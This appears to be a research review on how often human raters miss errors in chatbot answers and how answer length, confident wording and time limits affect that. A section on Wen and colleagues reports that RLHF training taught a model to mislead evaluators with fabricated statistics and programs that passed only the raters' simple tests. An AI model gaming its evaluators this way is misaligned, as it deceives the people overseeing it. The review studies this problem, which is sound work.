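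PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) that came closer to ordinary use. In it, 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians didn't adequately correct the errors. If that is the range across the four errors, 65% to 75% of the physicians missed each one. The summaries include no comparison of drafts of different lengths.

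### Does the miss rate rise with length?

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They had 24 people who worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and technology each judge 15 answers that GPT-5 wrote in August 2025. The answers were to questions from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking, such as whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption.

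Each answer worked through the question step by step and ended with a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of them, the researchers planted a wrong conclusion and left the reasoning unchanged. Participants then answered the question "Is the LLM's response correct?"

The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words. Friedman and colleagues divided them into short, medium and long thirds, and used a regression model to estimate how often participants judged the answers in each third correctly. The miss rates below are 100% minus their figures for wrong answers.

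| Length of answer | Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | 95% interval | Right answers accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 75.5% | 58% to 87% | 71.5% | 53% to 85% |
| Medium | 45.8% | 29% to 64% | 81.1% | 72% to 88% |
| Long | 69.3% | 51% to 83% | 79.5% | 54% to 93% |

Participants accepted short answers about equally often whether they were right or wrong, so they couldn't tell the two apart. With medium answers, they accepted right ones 35 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With long answers, the difference was only 10 points.

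Friedman and colleagues had predicted that people would do best with medium answers. They suggest a possible "sweet spot", where readers get enough reasoning to examine but not so much that it overwhelms them. That's plausible, but the evidence is weak. The intervals for the three miss rates all overlap, though this doesn't rule out a real difference. By a rough calculation, the gap between short and medium answers is about 2.3 standard errors, while the gap between medium and long answers is only about 1.8. The miss rates for long and short answers are practically indistinguishable, and the estimate is slightly lower for long ones, so the study doesn't support a steady rise in missed errors with length.

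A more serious problem is that the answers of different lengths came from different questions. There were only seven wrong answers across the three length groups, or two to three per group on average, so one medium answer with an unusually obvious mistake could produce much of the dip.

Friedman and colleagues' model gives each question its own baseline difficulty, which makes the intervals more realistic. They argue that this also prevents differences in difficulty from being mistaken for effects of length, but no question appeared at two lengths, so the model cannot separate the effect of a long answer from that of a hard question. The model also has no similar term for participants, each of whom judged all seven wrong answers, so the intervals may be too narrow.

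Whether raters catch an error also depends on its type. Some participants noticed that a planted conclusion contradicted the reasoning just above it. One wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Catching such a contradiction requires attention but no outside knowledge. A false date in the middle of a long answer may not conflict with anything else in the text, so raters may need outside knowledge to catch it.

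Even the long answers didn't exceed 150 words, while GPT-4's unrestricted replies to the advice-column dilemmas averaged 281. An advantage of the design is that each wrong answer had a planted error in the same place, so the longer answers didn't contain more planted errors.

### Why people miss errors when they are looking

Two studies of longer or more varied answers suggest other reasons why people miss errors, although neither deliberately varied length. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked the answers sentence by sentence against accepted human answers, documentation and tutorials, and found that 52% contained at least one error and 77% were verbose. They labelled an answer verbose if it contained repetition, irrelevant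 material or background that the reader didn't need.

The researchers then asked 12 people to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Seven were graduate students, four were undergraduates and one was a professional software engineer. They had three to eight years of programming experience, and most called themselves proficient. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly. Participants had 20 minutes, enough for about five questions on average. They could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

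Participants failed to identify wrong ChatGPT answers 39% of the time. This per-answer miss rate is imprecise. The study produced 56 pairs of ratings, and about 35 of them would have included a wrong ChatGPT answer if participants reached all eight questions equally often. That gives a standard error of about eight percentage points, without counting the added uncertainty from having only five different wrong answers.

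When Kabir and colleagues asked participants what had misled them, seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, and two said the answers resembled human ones. The researchers found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missing errors, but in a study this small they could easily have overlooked one.

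Comprehensive answers are usually longer, so length may have played a part. But Kabir and colleagues didn't lengthen or shorten any answers, and the human and ChatGPT answers also differed in tone, structure and accuracy. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answers, which were wordier, only 35% of the time, and rated the human answers as more concise, more useful and more often correct.

Kabir and colleagues stress that 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were wrong, but five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the study (63%) were wrong overall. Participants preferred a ChatGPT answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 63% and 77% could be due to chance. The 77% figure shows that errors often didn't stop participants from preferring an answer, but not that errors made an answer more appealing.

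Confident wording may also hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked five language models (Llama 2 13B, Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and two versions of Cohere's Command) to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts told the model to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others told it to respond assertively, as if very knowledgeable.

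Crowdworkers marked which of seven types of error each answer contained. The researchers acted as the experts, checking a sample of 300 answers themselves. They call their own labels a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate of the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found each type of error, excluding answers in which the model refused to do the task.

| Type of error | Ordinary: crowd | Ordinary: researchers | Cautious: crowd | Cautious: researchers | Assertive: crowd | Assertive: researchers |
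|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 4.3% | 20.3% | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Misrepresents the request | 5.0% | 15.2% | 8.5% | 14.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Irrelevant material | 6.3% | 10.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Repetition | 3.2% | 5.1% | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Self-contradiction | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Wrong format or length | 3.2% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

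With ordinary wording, the researchers found false statements in almost five times as many answers as the crowdworkers did. Even if every answer the crowdworkers flagged did contain a false statement, they missed 79% of the answers that had one. By the same calculation, they missed 43% when the wording was cautious and 91% when it was assertive. The difference between simple vocabulary (80% missed) and complex vocabulary (76%) was much smaller.

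These percentages are rough. The researchers' figures appear to come from only 50 to 60 answers per style, so the rise in false statements from 12.5% to 24.6% means about 14 answers instead of 6. The crowd's figures combine about four people's votes on each answer, so an error that only one of them spotted would usually count as missed. But the crowd reported fewer false statements in assertive answers than in cautious ones, while the researchers found more. This is fairly good evidence that confident wording makes errors easier to overlook.

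The crowdworkers missed all these errors despite instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, perhaps partly because they worked quickly. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. That left little time to look for seven types of error in each answer, let alone search the web.

Length could also explain some of the difference in miss rate between cautious and assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues observed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. Shorter answers are also quicker to check. Because wording and length changed together, the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

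An appendix on answer length shows that crowdworkers' quality ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. Crowdworkers reported more false statements in the shortest and longest answers than in those of medium length. But these counts include only the errors they noticed, so they don't show how many errors they missed at each length. Crowdworkers may have reported more errors in the longest answers because those answers contained more, because they checked them more carefully, or both.

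The error rates in these two studies come from 2023 chatbots and are weak evidence about current ones. Raters may also miss a different share of errors now, because a better chatbot may make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving mainly those that are hard to spot.

### More errors to find

Readers may miss more errors in a longer answer because it contains more errors or because they are less likely to catch each one. Only the second would mean that length itself makes people worse at checking.

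In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how the number of errors changes with length. (They are not the Zhao and colleagues who built SciArena.) They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. An automatic checker split each biography into individual facts, compared them with a Wikipedia page, and searched Google for any that the page didn't support.

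At 100 words, 94.5% of the facts had support, compared with 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other topics, such as the Hendra virus, the share fell only from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

In the biographies, the error rate per fact rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has five times as many facts as a 100-word one and about 8.6 times as many errors. The greater number of facts contributes more to that increase than their lower reliability does.

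Longer answers contain more errors because they add detail. Padding alone should leave the number of distinct errors about the same, spread over more words.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the higher error rate. One was that early mistakes lead to later ones, but when they planted an error in the opening sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%). Another was that the model loses accuracy as the preceding text gets longer, but a longer preceding passage on another topic made almost no difference to the accuracy of a 200-word section about the person's career.

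They favour the explanation that the model runs out of facts it can produce reliably. To test this, they compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts, covering the same topics overall. Spreading the words over two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. In a published example, a 100-word biography of an Indian judge correctly gives February 2010 as the start of his term as chief justice of a court, while the 200-word version gives 2009.

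The checker makes these results less certain. In a validation test, it disagreed with the majority of human checkers on about 11% of facts, a larger share than the errors it found in GPT-4o's biographies. It also counted a fact as an error if it found no support. The more obscure facts in a longer biography may be harder to find online, so some of the measured decline could reflect missing sources. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge conflicting earlier work, including a study by Zhou and colleagues (2024) in which longer descriptions did not contain more invented material.

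*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that the answers from the model Mistral that another AI system judged wrong tended to be longer than those it judged correct. This makes the result from Steyvers and colleagues more troubling, since their participants placed more confidence in longer explanations. But the comparison is between different answers, so it doesn't show that making an answer longer makes it wrong.

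An invented example shows how more errors can change the miss rate even if readers check every claim equally well. Suppose that each claim in an answer has a 10% chance of being false, and that a rater catches each false claim with a fixed probability. For an answer with n claims, an error rate of e and a catch rate of c, the average number of missed errors is n × e × (1 − c). The share of wrong answers in which the rater catches nothing is

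((1 − ec)^n − (1 − e)^n) / (1 − (1 − e)^n).

The term (1 − ec)^n is the chance that the rater catches nothing. Subtracting (1 − e)^n removes the answers that had no errors, and dividing limits the result to wrong answers.

| Measure | 5 claims, half of errors caught | 20 claims, half of errors caught | 20 claims, a quarter of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
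| Average number of missed errors | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Miss rate per error | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Wrong answers in which the rater catches nothing | 45% | 27% | 55% |
| Answers with at least one missed error | 23% | 64% | 79% |

If an answer grows from 5 claims to 20 and the rater catches the same share of errors, the rater misses four times as many. Yet the share of wrong answers in which the rater notices no errors falls from 45% to 27%, because having more errors to find makes noticing at least one more likely. With longer answers, the same rater can therefore seem worse by the first measure and better by the second, even though the catch rate hasn't changed.

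Raters can therefore miss the same share of wrong answers even when they catch a smaller share of the errors in them. The rater would overlook 45% of the wrong 20-claim answers, the same share as for the short ones, if the chance of catching each error fell from 50% to about 33%. The same reasoning applies to Kabir and colleagues' figure of 39%. If each wrong answer contained two errors and participants caught each one independently, they would have missed about 63% of the individual errors.

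The example treats errors as independent, which seems a reasonable approximation. Zhao and colleagues found that one false statement made the next only slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1) and had no clear effect on later ones. The chances of catching each error are probably less independent, since a rater who spots one mistake may check the rest of the answer more carefully.

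### The same error at two lengths

To measure whether length makes an error harder to catch, an experiment must put the same error in a short and a long version of one answer. No published experiment appears to have done this with human raters. Wu and Aji came close, but their long and short answers were written separately, and their raters didn't mark the mistakes.

The closest experiment, described in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), tested how well AI models found known errors in scientific papers of up to 140,000 characters. For 36 errors, the researchers also gave the models only the page that contained the mistake. With only that page, OpenAI's o3 found 8.5 percentage points more of the errors, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick found about two points more. Qwen 2.5, a weaker model on this task, did about equally badly either way. People may respond differently, and an entire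 paper is far longer than most chatbot answers, but the method would work with human raters.

Researchers could apply this method to an answer like the earlier one about a wine stain. They would insert an error, such as telling the reader to put the shirt in the dryer while the stain is still visible, in the same words into the 50-word answer and a padded 100-word version. Each person would see only one version. If people caught the error less often in the padded version, the extra words would be responsible. Testing correct versions too would show whether the padding had made people less observant or just more willing to accept any long answer.

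Such an experiment would need nearly 400 judgments of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 50% to 60%. Friedman and colleagues had an average of 56 judgments of wrong answers at each length.

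## Judging answers under a time limit

Raters who are short of time might rely on length more, because they can see at a glance that an answer is long but have to read it to find out whether it is right. Or they might rely on it less, if they read only the opening of each answer.

A direct test would need a short and a padded version of the same answers. Researchers would randomly assign raters to one version and randomly give them either little time or plenty. No published study appears to have done this with chatbot answers. (Wu and Aji made their crowdworkers wait at least 20 seconds, but a minimum doesn't hurry anyone.)

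An invented example shows why all four groups are necessary. Without a time limit, raters accept a wrong answer 50% of the time when it is short and 55% when it is padded. With a limit, they accept the short answer 55% of the time and the padded one 70%. Padding adds 5 points without a limit and 15 points with one, so the limit increases the effect of length by 10 points. Testing only raters with a limit would show the 15-point effect but not whether the limit contributed to it. Testing only padded answers would show that raters do worse with a limit, but not that the limit affects padded answers more than short ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference, researchers would need about 750 judgments in each group, or 3,000 in total.

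### Wrong answers accepted before and after training

The closest evidence comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They set time limits but varied the model rather than the length of its answers. They had people judge a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, without telling them which were which, to test whether the training made the model more correct or only more convincing.

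The reading task used questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. The model picked one of two possible answers and wrote an argument for it. Evaluators saw the passage, the question, both options and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students.

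In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues first hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a practice phase, so the remaining evaluators were probably more careful than typical crowdworkers.

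For the reading task, the researchers trained the model once with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and once with a reward model that imitated votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. A pilot had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

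Evaluators rated their confidence that each output was correct, and a rating above 50% counted as accepting it. The first two columns of figures below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | Rise | All judgments mistaken, before | All judgments mistaken, after |
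|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the main increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs in both cases. The model's outputs were barely more likely to be correct after training. With the first reward, evaluators then misjudged 58.5% of the reading questions, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

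The error rate rose for most evaluators: 71% and 76% of those in the two reading comparisons and 90% of those in programming. The programming comparison had few evaluators, and its result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The payment scheme doesn't easily explain the rise, because the same scheme applied before and after training. It did discourage evaluators from answering "unsure", which may have led some to accept wrong outputs.

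### Length and hurry as possible causes

Wen and colleagues don't report whether training made the outputs longer, and they don't test length as a cause. Length is a plausible cause, since *A Long Way to Go* found that similar training lengthened answers. In one published example, about the funding of open-access journals, the argument grew from about 105 words before training to more than 150 afterwards. Much of the later version consists of supposed quotations full of economic statistics, which the researchers say the model fabricated. An evaluator accepted it because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The statistics lengthened the argument, but the evaluator's comment is about the evidence they seemed to provide.

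The researchers' own explanation is also about content. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and one started as a case for option A and ended as a case for B. After training, each argument supported a single answer, and the fallacies were harder to spot.

The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

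Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct, and the acceptance of wrong outputs then rose much less. This suggests that the problem came from the qualities the human-based rewards favoured rather than from the training method itself. Those qualities could include length, consistency and the appearance of evidence.

The study doesn't show what effect the time limits had, because everyone had the same limit for a given task. The limit on the reading task was tight. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 3,800 words. In a different experiment, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (*Tracing How Annotators Think*, 2025) timed crowdworkers at about a third of a second per word as they compared chatbot answers. At that speed, an evaluator who spent all three minutes on the passage and none on the argument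 could read about 550 words, or a seventh of an average passage.

Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, so any extra time they spent on a longer argument left less time to check the passage. This is one way that length and time pressure could interact, but to show that they did, Wen and colleagues would have had to give some evaluators more time and vary the length of the arguments.

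Time pressure may not be the whole explanation. The people whose judgments were used for the first reward model had no time limit, yet training on those judgments still produced more misleading arguments. People without a time limit may have some of the same weaknesses, or the reward model may have imitated their judgments poorly.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how much time participants had, but they were writing from a set of documents rather than rating answers. More time improved their comprehension. It also led those who began without a chatbot to consult many more documents, while those who had one from the start consulted only a few more. If raters behave similarly, a longer limit may not lead to much more checking. The experiment also varied when people could use the chatbot, but not the length of its answers.

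### How long raters take

Raters often work quickly even without a strict limit. In *PersonaJudge*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) timed 32 professional annotators as they compared answers from HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset. The median judgment took 48 seconds for harmlessness and 47 for helpfulness. These figures exclude idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, which removes breaks but may also remove time spent reading without touching the mouse.

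CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, report 419 seconds per comparison, almost nine times as long. They excluded unusually long and short times and don't say whether 419 seconds is a mean or a median. Their annotators compared long answers to deliberately difficult questions and could consult a source document. The annotators also highlighted passages they liked or disliked, about 415 words per answer on average, so the answers probably had at least 400 words unless many highlights overlapped.

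Yang and colleagues allowed their attorneys up to 20 minutes per evaluation, but the attorneys typically took about two. They therefore chose to work quickly, and a shorter limit might have changed little unless it was very short.

People also differ widely in how long they take on the same task. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people rated pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. The fastest took a median of 108 seconds per pair, and the slowest took 418.

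A quick judgment can still be a careful one. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that faster responses often indicate stronger preferences, because people need less time when one answer is clearly better, though response times also depend on the rater's usual speed and the complexity of the task. Similarly, de Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed with each other had read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word) than those who agreed (315).

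Existing timing data is a poor substitute for an experiment. If researchers divided old judgments into quick and slow ones, the quick group would contain more easy comparisons and more fast readers. Either difference, rather than haste, could explain a stronger preference for long answers in that group.

### What a rater could read in 48 seconds

At the two speeds from de Langis and colleagues, reading two 400-word answers would take a rater roughly 252 seconds at the faster speed (800 words × 0.315 seconds per word) and 270 seconds at the slower one (800 × 0.338). These figures are only an illustration, since nobody timed these raters on answers of that length.

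These speeds are probably slower than ordinary reading. The 300 crowdworkers had to uncover blurred text with the mouse, and some people who tried the system complained that it slowed them down. The last row of the table therefore assumes a reader who is twice as fast.

| Time per word | Time to read two 400-word answers | Words read in 48 seconds | Share of both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 338 milliseconds | 270 seconds | 142 | 18% |
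| 315 milliseconds | 252 seconds | 152 | 19% |
| 158 milliseconds (assumed) | 126 seconds | 304 | 38% |

At the measured speeds, a rater with 48 seconds could read about 75 words of each answer or, if they read only one answer, a little over a third of it. Even the faster reader couldn't finish a single answer. These figures exclude time to read the question or make a decision.

The annotators in He and colleagues' study had much less to read. In the sample that de Langis and colleagues took from the same collection, the two answers averaged 142 and 130 words. Reading both would still take around 90 seconds at the measured speeds, nearly twice the median judging time. The annotators must have read faster, skipped some of the text, or read some of it during the excluded pauses.

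The time raters spent on the stories was closer to the time needed to read them. Two 450-word stories take 284 to 304 seconds to read at the measured speeds, and the median time per pair was 312 seconds. That would leave almost no time to rate six qualities, so typical raters probably read somewhat faster or skimmed. The fastest rater's median was 108 seconds, enough to read just over a third of the two stories at the measured speeds.

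De Langis and colleagues found that the words raters skipped clustered near the ends of answers, especially in the answer the rater rejected. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to track where crowdworkers looked while reading chatbot answers. On average, people paid more attention to the early part of an answer, and they spent a larger share of their time on that part when the answer was longer. Some barely read the answer at all. Webcam tracking is imprecise, but both methods show the same general pattern.

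A hurried rater may miss an error near the end of a long answer because they never reach it. That would raise the miss rate even if the rater had no tendency to trust longer answers. An experiment could separate these explanations by planting some errors in the opening sentence and others near the end, and adding all the padding after the opening. If a time limit made people miss more of the late errors in padded answers but no more of the early ones, unread text would be the likely cause. If they also missed more of the early errors, which they had probably read, the answer's length would have affected their judgment.
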